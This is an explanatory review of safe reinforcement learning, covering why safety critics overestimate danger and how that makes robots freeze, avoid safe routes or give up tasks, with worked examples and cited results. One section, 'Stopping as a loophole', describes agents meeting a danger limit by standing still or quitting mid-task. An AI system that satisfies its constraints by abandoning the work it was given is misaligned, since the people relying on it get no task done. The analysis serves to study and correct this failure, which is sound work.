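The full method reached the target in 78% of runs on a navigation task and 89% on a simulated aircraft task, compared with 62% and 74% for an earlier reach-avoid method given the same amount of training. Two competitors, Sauté and CPPO, often stayed somewhere safe instead of finishing, yet their average costs on the navigation task were 74 and 97, compared with 62 for the full method. The paper attributes their failures to their strict handling of cost limits in tasks where every step incurs a cost. But these failures are weak evidence about discounting, because the paper held the competitors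 to a harsh cost limit, based on the lowest costs its own method had achieved.

For a critic that estimates failure, discounting instead lowers the danger estimate, but it can still make an agent too cautious. To block an action that is certain to cause a collision 300 steps later, a designer has to set the threshold below 5%, and the filter then also rejects an action with a 5% chance of an immediate collision. Zhang and colleagues' theorem has the same problem. If a dead end can take up to H steps to end in failure, its estimate can be as low as γ^(H−1), and the theorem sets the threshold at γ^H. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2024) argues that discounting makes safety critics less accurate and forces designers to use conservative thresholds, which limit exploration.

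### The worst critic and the worst outcomes

Designers who use the highest of several critics' estimates inflate danger on purpose, but they don't directly choose by how much, because that depends on how far the critics disagree. If four critics have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the highest estimate is on average 1.03σ above the truth.

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* compares the highest of four cost estimates with the remaining cost budget while the agent is running. An action predicted to exceed the budget becomes less likely but remains possible. For example, a predicted overspend of 3 units cuts the action's weight to about 5%. The filter also multiplies the remaining budget by 1.25 or 1.5 before the comparison, which offsets some of the pessimism.

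The results varied a lot between two simulated running robots, Ant and HalfCheetah. The filter raised Ant's average return from 248 to 324 and cut its average cost from 1.34 to 0.34. It cut HalfCheetah's average cost from 1.84 to 0.35, but also lowered its average return from 253 to 154. The budgets ranged from 0 to 5, so HalfCheetah left most of its budget unused.

The paper suggests that the caution on HalfCheetah comes from errors in a model that predicts the robot's next internal state. Those errors were about five times as large as on the next-worst task. This explanation is weak, because the filter does not use the model's predictions when it chooses actions. The paper also found that the prediction errors changed the estimated cost, in the critic's own units, less on HalfCheetah than on any other task.

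Another check tested whether each estimate was at least as large as the cost just incurred plus the discounted estimate for the next step. Using the highest estimate instead of the average raised the share of steps that passed from 79% to 90% on a car task, but lowered it from 73% to 71% on HalfCheetah. Taking the highest estimate also raises the estimate for the next step, so the current estimate can still fall short. None of these checks compares the estimates with the costs that actually followed, so how far the filter overestimated danger on HalfCheetah remains unknown.

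Other methods are pessimistic about outcomes. *WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of why a limit on the average cost may not be enough. An agent can move or wait at each of two steps, and every move brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. If it moves 90% of the time, its average cost per episode is 1.8, below the limit of 1.95. But in 81% of episodes it moves twice, for a cost of 2, which breaks the limit.

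Their method, Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic, instead limits the average cost of the worst share q of outcomes, a measure called conditional value at risk. It assumes that costs follow a bell curve, which gives

tail cost = mean + k × standard deviation

where k depends on q and is about 1.75 for the worst tenth. A route with a mean cost of 10 and a standard deviation of 10 has a tail cost of 27.5. If the hospital requires the worst tenth of trips to average no more than 25, the robot is right to reject this route. The tail cost becomes an overestimate when the critic gets the spread wrong. With a true standard deviation of 2, the tail cost would be only 13.5, and the route would be acceptable.

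Errors can matter more when a method estimates cost from a smaller share of the worst outcomes. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) proves that the error in the estimated cost of the worst fraction q of outcomes is at most the critic's root-mean-square error divided by √q. This limit is 3.2 times the critic's error for the worst tenth of outcomes and ten times for the worst hundredth, and the error can go in either direction. The assumed shape of the cost distribution also matters. According to Yang, Simão and colleagues, in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, a bell curve may underestimate cost, while a more flexible method that learns the distribution's quantiles makes the agent more conservative.

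*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) describes a maze in which a worst-case agent gave up on a task it could have completed. The maze has two routes to the goal. The short one usually has a low cost, but occasionally a guard appears and the cost rises far above the limit. The long one has a fixed cost within the limit. An agent that considered only average cost took the short route. When the guard was rare enough, the worst-case agent, Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic, took neither. This was excessively cautious because the long route met the limit. McCarthy and colleagues reason that the agent had overestimated the long route's cost and explored too little.

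Their remedy is to train several cost critics and subtract a multiple of the standard deviation of the critics' estimates from the mean, the reverse of Wu and colleagues' upper confidence bound. Only the policy that collects data uses these optimistic estimates, so the policy the agent is learning still has to meet the worst-case limit. With this change, the agent found the long route.

### Danger spreads to similar states

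If a critic were a table with a separate entry for every state and action, one collision would directly change only one entry. A neural network uses the same parameters for all of them, so an update in one place also changes the estimate elsewhere. For a small update after an error at (s,a), the change at another pair (s′,a′) is roughly

learning rate × error at (s,a) × [∇Q_C(s,a) · ∇Q_C(s′,a′)]

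where ∇Q_C lists how much the estimate changes with each parameter. The more parameters two situations share, the more danger spreads from one to the other.

For example, suppose a simple critic estimates danger by adding one weight for narrow places and another for people nearby, both starting at zero. The robot hits someone in a narrow corridor, so the target is 1. With a learning rate of 0.25, each weight rises to 0.25. The critic now estimates the danger at 50% in a crowded corridor and 25% in an empty one, although nothing has gone wrong in an empty corridor. Safe trips through empty corridors would lower that estimate, but the robot has to make them.

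In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025), an agent had to cross a small island, drawn as a grid. Entering the water ended the episode with a penalty, and the agent earned a reward only at the goal. The researchers used four layouts so that the agent couldn't just memorise a route. After early failures, the agent gave low values to every state, not just those near the water. It then moved back and forth between two or three cells near the start until the episode timed out at 100 steps.

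A second agent also received its distance from the nearest water. It learned to give low values to cells beside the water and high values to cells further away. It explored more of the island and reached the goal. The network in this experiment estimated reward with the penalty included, so it was not a separate safety critic. But the comparison suggests that the first agent was too cautious because it could not tell risky cells from safe ones.

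A real robot rarely knows its exact distance from danger, so Mani and colleagues train a second network to estimate it. They label each state in past runs with the number of steps before the agent reached an unsafe state. The network learns a probability for each number of steps, up to a fixed horizon, and the agent receives these probabilities as extra input. Across four simulated tasks, this made several existing algorithms learn faster and fail less during training. But the labels depend on what the agent did. If its early policies often moved into the water from a harmless cell, that cell will look closer to danger than it would be under a better policy. For some algorithms, the method discards data from older policies, which should reduce this problem.

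### When "everything is unsafe" is a consistent answer

Castellano and colleagues study critics with only two possible values, 0 for safe and 1 for unsafe. Their rule for an environment without randomness is

b(s,a) = 1 if s is a failure state; otherwise the smallest b(s′,a′) over all next actions a′

where s′ is the state that follows. An action is unsafe only if every way of continuing leads to failure, which is the same idea as a dead end. The correct labels satisfy this rule, but so does calling everything unsafe. If every value on the right is 1, the smallest is also 1, and the rule returns 1 for every state and action. Training that only makes the labels agree with one another cannot detect the mistake.

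Castellano and colleagues prove that in every other solution, the states marked safe really are safe, and the agent cannot reach them from any state marked unsafe. Such a solution can still be too cautious. Suppose a one-way door leads from the lobby to a ward where the robot could stay safely forever. Marking the lobby safe and the whole ward unsafe satisfies the rule, because every action in the ward keeps the robot there. The robot would then never deliver linen to the ward.

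A discount factor removes these false solutions, because a harmless state with a value of 1 would then need a value of γ, which is less than 1. However, discounting also distorts estimates of distant failures. Castellano and colleagues keep the undiscounted rule and give the critic a set of situations known to be safe, with their labels fixed at 0. They observed that this helps stop the critic from marking everything unsafe. Their experiments used a simulated pendulum, and many safety critics use discounting, so it is unclear how often this collapse happens in larger systems.

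## How a high estimate becomes freezing, avoidance or giving up

An overestimate can affect the robot's behaviour through the filter or the multiplier λ. Either way, the robot stops only if stopping looks better than moving. It often does, because a danger limit usually includes no penalty for leaving the task unfinished.

### When the filter rejects every action

Suppose the linen robot reaches a doorway. The room beyond is empty, and driving slowly through the door ends in a collision only 1% of the time. But the robot hit several door frames early in training, and its critic now gives these estimates:

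| Action | Estimated danger |
|---|---|
| Drive through at normal speed | 35% |
| Drive through slowly | 18% |
| Turn away | 14% |
| Stay put | 11% |

The rejection threshold ε is 10%. The policy proposes driving through slowly, and the filter rejects this because its estimate is 18%. The filter also rejects the other three actions for exceeding the threshold, even staying put, whose estimate is high because it also covers what the robot will do next. The fallback rule then picks the action with the lowest estimate, which is staying put. At the next step the robot is still in the doorway and the critic gives the same four estimates, so the robot stays put again, and this repeats until time runs out. The critic may correctly rate the room itself as safe, but that doesn't help because the filter checks only the actions the robot could take now.

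*Learning to be Safe* uses this fallback and describes a similar outcome. When no sampled action passed the filter, the chosen action typically steadied the robot and limited the reward it could earn for the rest of the episode. The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues' experiments suggest that a high estimate alone does not freeze a robot with this fallback. The robot freezes only if standing still also ranks as the safest option. If the policy proposes only forward movements at different speeds, the robot will creep through the door.

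Formal guarantees for filters tend to assume that an acceptable action always exists. The proof in *Learning to be Safe* assumes that every safe state has an action with an estimate below the threshold. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) defines its filter only for states that have at least one safe action. If the critic overestimates danger, the filter may reject every action even when the robot has a safe one, and the designer has to decide what the robot does then.

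The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two common replacements for a rejected action. One is a random choice among the safe actions, which is impossible if the filter rejects every action. The other is an action from a separate failsafe controller, which for a wheeled robot would probably just be braking.

Markgraf and colleagues study filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, using mathematical constraints instead of a learned critic to determine what is safe. Suppose such a filter allows only speeds up to 0.1 metres per second in the doorway. Proposals of 0.5 and 1 metre per second both become 0.1 and earn the same reward, so the agent can't tell from the reward which was closer to the limit. A common remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the size of the correction. But if the limit had come from a critic that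 overestimates danger, this penalty would train the policy itself to propose crawling, and the robot might keep crawling even if the designer removed the filter.

A recovery policy can also work against the task policy. If the task policy drives a robot towards a door and the recovery policy backs it away, the robot makes no progress. Zhang and colleagues compared safe-learning methods and warn that this conflict leaves agents stuck near the edges of safe regions, but their results show little of it. Recovery RL scored 12.2 on a navigation task, compared with 13.7 for an unconstrained agent, and 0.78 compared with 0.80 in simulated driving.

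Zhang and colleagues' method adjusts a risky action in small increments to lower its estimated danger. It stops when the estimate falls below a threshold or after 20 adjustments of 0.05, which are just enough to reduce a full-throttle command of 1 to 0. The method earned a reward of only 6.4 on the navigation task. But it still violated the safety constraint in 1.5% of the task's steps, and the target was zero, so the low reward does not show that it was too cautious.

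A filter can also scale its intervention to the estimated risk. The filter in *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics* (Chen and Nan, 2026) leaves low-risk actions unchanged, slightly adjusts moderate-risk ones, and hands control to a recovery policy only when the risk is high. When a robot arm had to lift an object over a wall, the filter raised the number of collision-free runs from 9 in 150 to 130 in 150, and task success from 90% to 95%. In one run, the original policy stalled at the wall, and the filter's corrections lifted the arm over it. The thesis did not test a critic that overestimates risk, but its results show that a filter can intervene often without freezing the robot.

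A filter can also make an agent avoid a region. In another experiment in *Learning to be Safe*, an agent with noisy movements could reach its goal by a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by a longer route around them. It took the bridge when the threshold ε was 0.2 and went around when ε was 0.05. Multiplying every estimate by four has the same effect on a filter as dividing the threshold by four, so a critic that overestimated danger fourfold would make the agent go around even with ε = 0.2. Here the detour only takes longer, but if the bridge were the only route, the agent would never reach its goal.

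### How λ turns the agent against its task

An overestimate can also stop a robot that has no filter, through the danger penalty in training. After each round, training updates the penalty's multiplier:

new λ = max(0, λ + K × (cost − χ))

where K sets the step size. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls λ a learned price for breaking the limit. It matters where the cost in this formula comes from. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, use the cost the agent actually incurred, so λ falls once the agent stops getting into trouble. Bharadhwaj and colleagues add the inflated critic's estimate to the measured failure rate. (The update printed in their appendix would lower λ when danger is too high, which looks like a sign error.)

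If λ depends only on the critic's estimates, it may never come down. Suppose the limit χ is 2% and the critic's estimate is 3% even for standing still. Every round then raises λ, whatever the agent does, until the estimated danger outweighs reward everywhere.

Even if standing still has an estimate of zero, an inflated critic can hide a good option. Suppose the robot can take a direct route to the ward, take a detour, or stand still, and χ is 2%. Each option's score is its reward minus λ times its danger:

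| Option | Reward | True danger | True score at λ = 150 | Inflated danger | Inflated score at λ = 45 | Inflated score at λ = 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 10 | 4% | 4.0 | 20% | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Detour | 6 | 1% | 4.5 | 15% | −0.75 | −2.25 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Leaving aside policies that pick a route at random, the robot should take the detour, because the direct route breaks the limit and standing still earns nothing. With the true figures, the robot switches from the direct route to the detour when λ rises to 4/0.03, or about 133, and the detour remains best until λ reaches 600.

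With the inflated figures, raising λ moves the robot from the direct route, which is too risky, to standing still, and it never chooses the detour. The detour's score falls to zero at λ = 40, where the direct route still scores 2. The direct route's score falls to zero at λ = 50, and above that standing still scores highest.

The detour is never best because inflation lowers the ratio between the two estimated dangers, not because the average error is large. For the detour to be best at some λ, the direct route must look more than 10/6, or about 1.7, times as dangerous. The true ratio is 4, but inflation cuts it to 1.3. If the critic instead multiplied every true danger by ten, it would put the direct route at 40% and the detour at 10%. The average error for the two routes would rise from 15 to 22.5 points, but the ratio would still be 4, and the detour would be best between λ = 13 and λ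 = 60. If training updates λ from measured failures, the robot would then find the detour. If training uses the critic's estimates, their level matters too, because 10% is above the limit and λ would keep rising past 60, where the detour is no longer best.

Training also doesn't settle once λ reaches a switching point. With the true figures, the detour is below the danger limit, so λ falls until the direct route is best again. If the policy switches immediately, it spends two rounds on the detour for every round on the direct route, which gives an average danger of exactly 2% and an average reward of 7.3. With the inflated figures and λ based on measured failures, the policy spends equal time on the direct route and standing still, which gives an average reward of 5.

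If λ is updated from the inflated estimates instead, each round on the direct route adds 0.18K and each round of standing still removes only 0.02K. The robot then stands still for nine rounds out of ten, with an average reward of 1 and a true danger of 0.4%. A designer who stops training at a random moment will probably get a robot that does not move.

### Overshoot and slow recovery

The update adds up past violations, so λ depends on the agent's history as well as its present behaviour. It keeps rising until the cost falls to the limit, and its high value at that point then pushes the cost well below the limit.

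Recovery is slow if the limit is strict. Cost cannot fall below zero, so λ can drop by at most K × χ per round, but it can rise much faster. Suppose K = 100, χ = 2%, and the untrained robot fails in 22% of its episodes for ten rounds. Each round adds 20, which brings λ to 200. With the true figures from the route example, a λ of 200 does no harm, because the detour is the best choice. With the inflated figures, the robot stands still. λ then falls by only 2 per round, so it takes 75 rounds to get back to 50. With a limit of zero, this rule can never lower λ.

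Stooke and colleagues found that costs oscillated, or overshot and settled slowly, in most of the Safety Gym tasks they tried. A larger K reduced the oscillations but also lowered the final return. On a task with a four-legged robot, a fast-moving λ made training alternate between optimizing almost entirely for reward and almost entirely for cost. Zhang and colleagues also found that a high learning rate for λ could sharply reduce performance, and they recommend updating λ much more slowly than the policy. But a slow λ lets more violations build up before the penalty takes effect.

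Stooke and colleagues' remedy makes λ respond to the present as well:

λ = max(0, K_P × current excess + K_I × accumulated excess + K_D × latest rise in cost)

The first term drops as soon as the cost does, and the last term reacts to a rising cost before the cost crosses the limit. With the first term added, most of the oscillations disappeared and returns stayed high over a wide range of K_I.

Other methods limit the effect of early failures. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) notes that the accumulated excess grows rapidly when the limit is tight and the starting policy is unsafe, and replaces it with a weighted average in which violations count for less as they age. If each update gives the newest value a weight of 10%, an old violation loses about 90% of its influence after 22 updates. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the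 Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, start with a limit equal to the agent's current cost and gradually tighten it to χ. Their full method, which also estimates and cancels disturbances in the cost, reduced the rate of violations by up to 74% with competitive reward. This is good evidence that training became steadier, but it only indirectly suggests that excessive caution decreased.

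Designers can also cap λ. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the cap at the largest tested value that keeps the average return above 75% of its value at λ = 0. On most tasks, λ peaked within three episodes at less than half the cap, then declined slowly. A cap can keep a robot moving, but it cannot restore an option that the critic's estimates have ruled out. In the route example with inflated estimates, a cap of 45 would keep the robot on the direct route, at twice the allowed danger.

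Some methods learn a separate λ for each state, so that the penalty can be high near a staircase and low in an open lobby. A neural network has to supply these values, and *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the network can spread high penalties from hazards to safe places nearby. The agent may then avoid those places even if the critic correctly rates them as safe.

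### Stopping as a loophole

A danger limit does not require the agent to finish its task, so a robot can satisfy it by standing still, as long as running out of time does not count as a failure. Only the reward encourages the robot to move. Once λ makes the reward's influence too weak, standing still is optimal under the training objective.

An agent can also meet a risk limit by quitting partway. Suppose a robot has a 0.05% chance of hitting someone at each step. A trip of 100 steps carries a total risk of 4.9%, which exceeds a 2% limit. If the robot can end the episode after 30 steps, it can meet the limit with a risk of 1.5%, but it leaves the trip unfinished.

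One response is to penalise a timeout. Let R be the reward for arriving, C the penalty for a collision and T the penalty for a timeout. A robot that must either cross or time out should cross if its collision risk is below

(R + T)/(R + C)

With R = 10, C = 490 and T = 0, the agent accepts a risk of up to 2%. Raising T to 10 doubles that to 4%. If T equals C, the agent accepts any risk short of a certain collision, which may partly explain why Malmir and colleagues' service robot hit people so often in crowded rooms.

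The alternative is to make completion a separate requirement, for example that the robot must arrive in at least 90% of episodes. The stochastic reach-avoid method does this by setting a required probability of success. Training can enforce such a requirement with a second multiplier, μ, which rewards completion and rises while the robot arrives too rarely. In the route example, μ raises the scores of the direct route and the detour but not of standing still. With the inflated estimates and μ = 10, the direct route is best until λ = 80, and the detour is best from there to about 107. Any μ above 6 makes the detour the best choice again for some range of λ.

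This works only if λ follows measured failures. If λ follows the critic's inflated estimates, which put both routes far above the 2% limit, the two requirements appear to conflict and both multipliers keep rising. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that a constraint that requires behaviour that takes long to discover can push its multiplier very high and destabilise training. The paper's remedy is to rescale the multipliers so that they and the weight on the main reward add up to 1. This keeps the updates to a manageable size, but it cannot reconcile requirements that really conflict.

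The two requirements conflict if the task cannot be done safely. Suppose the detour is closed and the direct route still has a true danger of 4%. Completing 90% of trips would then mean a danger of 3.6%, so no policy can meet both requirements. Whether the robot stands still or takes the dangerous route depends on which multiplier grows faster, and that depends on step sizes the designer may never have considered.

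It would be safer to give the danger limit priority and require the robot to finish its task only where some policy can do so within that limit. Elsewhere the robot could stop and call for help. But it would need a danger estimate to tell these situations apart, and a critic that overestimates danger would make it call for help even when the room ahead is empty.

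## Why an overestimate can last

An agent that underestimates danger usually discovers the error, but one that overestimates it may not collect the data that would reveal the mistake. Suppose the linen robot's critic rates a corridor as 1% dangerous when the true figure is 20%. The robot drives in and has its first collision after about five trips, and the critic learns from it. Now suppose the critic rates a corridor as 20% dangerous when the true figure is 1%, and the rejection threshold is 10%. The filter keeps the robot out, so the critic gets no new data about the corridor. The estimate therefore stays at 20%, and the filter continues to keep the robot out.

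Overestimates of danger cause no collisions and can last indefinitely, whereas underestimates cause collisions but tend to correct themselves. Gao and colleagues found underestimation, which is compatible with this because their finding covers only the situations that the current policy gets into. Overestimates are most likely to persist for actions that the policy no longer takes.

### How bad luck turns into avoidance

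Take a route that fails 5% of the time, and a robot that gives up on a route for good once its observed failure rate reaches 10%. One failure in the first ten trips is enough, since even a failure on the tenth trip brings the observed rate to 10%. The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

so at least 40% of robots would abandon an acceptable route. Others quit later, for instance after a second failure on the 18th trip, and the total comes to exactly half. To see why, keep a score that rises by 9 with each failure and falls by 1 with each success. The observed failure rate is 10% or more whenever the score is zero or higher. On average the score falls by 0.5 per trip. For a score that can fall only one point at a time, the chance of never getting back to zero equals this average fall, which is 50%.

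A robot with the same quitting rule would give up on a 1% route in 10% of runs and on a 9% route in 90% of runs.

Among the robots that quit within ten trips, the average observed failure rate is 33%, more than six times the true rate. For robots that keep going, the observed rate settles near 5%.

A robot that makes more trips before judging the route is less likely to reject it wrongly, but it risks more collisions. If it always made 100 trips first, it would reject the route in only 3% of runs. It would have five collisions on average during those trips, or 30 if the route's true failure rate were 30%.

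Filtering actions by a fixed threshold on a safety critic's estimate has much the same effect as an explicit rule for quitting. Safe trips through similar corridors may bring the estimate down, but training can also push it up. Conservative Safety Critics inflates the estimate for actions that the policy proposes more often than they appear in the stored data. If the policy keeps proposing an action and the filter keeps rejecting it, the action's share of those data shrinks and the inflation grows. In the table version with α = 0.5, the estimate for an action that the policy proposes 20% of the time is inflated by 0.5 when the action makes up 10% of the data, and by 0.75 when its share has dropped to 8%.

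### The hot stove effect

The general result comes from research on organisations. In *Adaptation as information restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) showed that learners can appear risk-averse simply because they repeat what has worked. They called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and never sits on one again, even a cold one. They noted that people usually attribute risk aversion and resistance to change to traits, such as a dislike of uncertainty.

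So a robot can avoid a safe route simply because it keeps accurate records and avoids whatever went badly before, even if its critic's estimates are not inflated and its limit is not strict.

Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to learners that still sample an option when it looks bad, but less often. Suppose many robots each make ten trips on the 5% route. Those with no failures make 90 more trips, and the rest make only ten more. The final observed failure rate, averaged over the robots, is 6.2%, although every trip had a 5% risk, because the unlucky robots collect too little new data to dilute their bad start. Agents trained with a danger penalty often keep a small chance of taking disfavoured actions, so their overestimates should shrink slowly.

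### A model of avoidance in people

Zorowitz, Momennejad and Daw (2020), in *Anxiety, Avoidance, and Sequential Evaluation*, offer a computational account of why anxious people avoid things that are far from any threat. Normally, a danger that one can avoid later is no reason to stay away now. A pedestrian who obeys traffic signals gains little by staying indoors. Zorowitz and colleagues propose that anxious people expect their own later choices to go wrong:

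Q(s,a) = r + γ × average over next states of [w × best next value + (1 − w) × worst next value]

With w = 1, this is the usual rule for an agent that expects to choose well. A lower w makes the agent more pessimistic about its future choices. This pessimism is mistaken, because the agent still picks the best action at each step.

In a test on a grid with one rewarding square and one harmful square, every square except the harmful one had a positive value when w = 1, including those right next to it. With w = 0.5, negative values spread outwards from the harmful square. With w = 0, they spread further and the agent took a wider detour.

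A modest increase in the critic's pessimism can spread the overestimate much farther from the hazard. In a simpler case, suppose a long corridor has a staircase at one end and a safe exit 20 steps away at the other, and the robot can move one step either way. The true danger is zero everywhere between the two, because the robot can always walk to the exit. If the critic instead assigns probability 1 − w to the worse move, its estimate of the danger five steps from the staircase is 0.1% for w = 0.8, 13% for w = 0.6 and 75% for w = 0.5.

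The model also fits some laboratory results. In one task, people earn money by pumping up a virtual balloon and lose it if the balloon bursts. Anxious people tend to stop earlier, and so does the model when w is low. In another task, people with more anxious personalities fled earlier from slow predators but not from fast ones. The model predicts this difference because only a slow predator leaves time for later choices to matter.

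On this account, an overestimate can last for two reasons. First, avoidance stops people from learning that the feared event does not happen (the hot stove effect). Second, correcting the pessimistic belief does not immediately correct the values it produced, because the learner has to revise them step by step. A designer who repairs a biased critic should expect a similar delay, especially in places the robot has stopped visiting.

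The model is a limited analogy for safety critics. It assumes that its agent is pessimistic, and most of its simulations calculate values from complete knowledge of the environment. More data would therefore not help its agent, although it would help a robot that had merely been unlucky. The most similar critic is one that estimates danger under a clumsy policy, but its assumption of bad choices may be correct.

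The human evidence is also mixed. In *Approach-avoidance reinforcement learning as a translational and computational model of anxiety-related avoidance*, people with more anxiety symptoms felt more anxious during the task but did not avoid more. Avoidance was weakly linked to a separate measure, unwillingness to experience negative emotions, but the link did not replicate in a second sample. Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, add that animals approach a new object, retreat and approach again, which a single, fixed pessimistic starting value cannot explain. These repeated visits give an animal some of the data that a robot with a safety filter never gets.

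### What early failures do to trained agents

Mani and colleagues found that their island agent shuttled between a few cells near its start. They attribute such behaviour to primacy bias, the lasting influence of an agent's earliest experiences. Penalties for early failures make the agent explore less, so it learns from a narrow set of data.

Resetting the network now and then makes the agent forget its bad start, but the agent also forgets what it learned from its failures. On the island, an agent with these resets failed significantly more often in training and performed little better than one without them.

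In a second test, a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom had to turn a pen to a target angle without dropping it. As Mani and colleagues lowered the limit on drops, the hand dropped the pen less often but also learned less of the task. At a limit of 0.01, or one drop in a hundred episodes, it stopped moving. They attribute this to early penalties, which is plausible, but they do not show that any policy could turn the pen within that limit. Staying still may therefore have been the correct response to such a strict limit. They set the limit to 0.1 for their main experiments.

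Those experiments tested their remedy, which gives the agent a learned estimate of how many steps it is from danger. The table shows its effect on Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), averaged over five training runs:

| Task | Measure | CPO | CPO with the extra input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | Return | 4,154 | 7,176 |
| | Failures during training | 6,667 | 4,797 |
| Simulated driving | Success rate | 8.8% | 47% |
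| | Total cost during training | 2,715 | 1,997 |
| PointGoal1 (navigation) | Return | 6.3 | 11.6 |

These agents earned more reward and failed less often, which suggests that they had learned to tell dangerous situations from safe ones. Boldness alone would probably have made them fail more often. The runs varied a lot, though, with a spread of 34 percentage points around the driving success rate. The input also did not help on every task. With it, Sauté RL's return on a button-pressing task fell from 1.45 to 1.01.

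The extra input also helped more when the network that produced it learned from many past policies' data than when it learned only from the current policy's data. If the current policy avoids half the building, it collects no data about that half.

### Where corrective data can come from

Someone has to take a route to find out how dangerous it is. To show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 5%, a robot needs 59 trips in a row without a failure, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. For a rate below 1%, it needs 299. If the robot makes these trips itself, the designer has to accept the chance that the route is as dangerous as the critic estimated. Otherwise, the designer has to rely on a simulator, another robot's records or some other source, such as the assumption in Bethell and colleagues' refinement step that similar places are equally safe.

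### Optimistic exploration

McCarthy and colleagues accept the risk during training. Their exploring policy uses an optimistic danger estimate, the mean of the critics' estimates minus k standard deviations. If two critics estimate the danger of a route at 4% and 12%, the mean is 8% and the standard deviation is 4 points, so with k = 2 the optimistic estimate is zero. The method shifts the policy's proposed action towards higher optimistic reward and lower optimistic cost. It also reduces the weight on cost wherever the optimistic estimate is below the limit. The shift shrinks to zero over training, so the optimism is temporary.

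In their guarded maze, the cost limit is 5. The long route always costs 4, while the short one costs 2 without the guard and 20 with the guard, an average of 4.7 when the guard appears 15% of the time. McCarthy and colleagues trained each agent ten times:

| Chance of a guard | Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic found the long route | With optimistic exploration |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 60% of runs | 100% |
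| 10% | 30% of runs | 80% |

This is direct evidence that the original agent's caution came from too little exploration, since both agents had the same cost limit and level of risk aversion. However, the researchers had helped the agents by placing a small bonus reward along the long route, which the agents had explored too little in early trials. On two standard navigation tasks, the differences in reward between the methods were smaller than the variation between runs.

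However, the method does not guarantee safety during training. In a driving simulator, agents that explored this way had about two to three times as many unsafe events in training as agents that explored within a cost budget.

Optimism also changes the estimate only when the critics disagree. If both give the route a 12% estimate, the standard deviation is zero and the optimistic estimate is still 12%. Critics that learn from the same few early collisions could well make the same mistake.

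### Exploration within a cost budget

COX-Q, the method of Li and colleagues, limits how far each exploratory action may depart from the current policy. While the estimated cost is within the limit χ, the agent explores in whatever direction promises more reward. Above the limit, it explores only in directions that neither lower the estimated reward nor raise the estimated cost. The mean of the critics' estimates then sets the length of the step:

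- if the step would lower the estimated cost, take the full step
- if it would raise the cost and the estimate is already above χ, do not take it
- if it would raise the cost and the estimate is within χ, go no further than (χ − estimate) / (rise in cost per unit of step)

For example, if the limit is 10, the estimated cost is 7 and each unit of movement raises it by 2, the agent may move up to 1.5 units. If the critic overestimated the cost at 9.6, the allowance would be 0.2 units, and at 12 it would be zero. The rule limits how much exploration can raise the estimated cost, but an overestimate can again stop the agent from exploring in a direction. The agent can still explore ways of lowering the estimated cost, but these may not lead it to the data it needs.

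Li and colleagues acknowledge that the exploration rule assumes accurate cost estimates. On walking tasks with a speed limit, where every step over the limit has an immediate cost, the rule kept costs during training near or below the budget. On navigation tasks, where costs are rare, the critics underestimated danger early on and the agents exceeded the budget, and the rule made little difference.

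A second control adjusts the maximum step size. According to the text, it should allow more exploration when recent costs are below the limit and less when they are above it, but the printed formula does the opposite. For their driving tests, Li and colleagues set the limit at just 0.01 and switched this control off, because the agent would have exceeded such a low limit throughout training and the control would have reduced its exploration to nothing.

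### Starting from a safe policy

SOOPER, the method of Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, starts with outside knowledge: a cautious policy, called the prior, that comes from a simulator or from recorded data. At each step, the agent may carry out its own exploratory action only if

cost so far + γᵗ × pessimistic estimate of the cost to come < χ

where t is the number of steps taken. Otherwise the prior takes over. The estimate assumes that the prior will be in control after this action. It comes from a learned model of the environment and includes an extra cost wherever the model is uncertain. Ignoring the discount, suppose the limit is 10 and the robot has already incurred a cost of 4. It may explore if the pessimistic estimate is 5, but has to hand over if the estimate is 7.

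This pessimism can wear off. Each trip provides data that make the model more certain, which lowers the extra cost and lets the robot go a little further next time. The robot also earns a bonus for visiting places where the model is uncertain, which encourages it to explore.

The agent practices mostly inside the learned model. An imagined episode ends wherever the prior would take over, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of what the prior would have earned from there. It therefore learns to avoid handing over control when it can safely do better itself. When Wendl and colleagues removed these endings, the agent continued to incur high costs.

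In five repeated runs on a real remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres, SOOPER earned about twice as much reward as its prior and stayed within the cost limit throughout training. But its formal guarantee depends on a lot of outside knowledge. The model's uncertainty must be well calibrated, and the prior must be safe in every environment the initial model considers plausible. The prior's expected cost must also be no higher, in every state, than that of the best policy that meets the limit.

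Another test shows how much the prior contributes. Wendl and colleagues halved the size of the target in a navigation task and compared several ways of learning to reach it. An agent that started from the prior but used braking as its fallback stayed within the limit but learned more slowly than SOOPER. Agents that had to learn the task from scratch did not master it within 200 episodes, including one that had the prior as a safe fallback.

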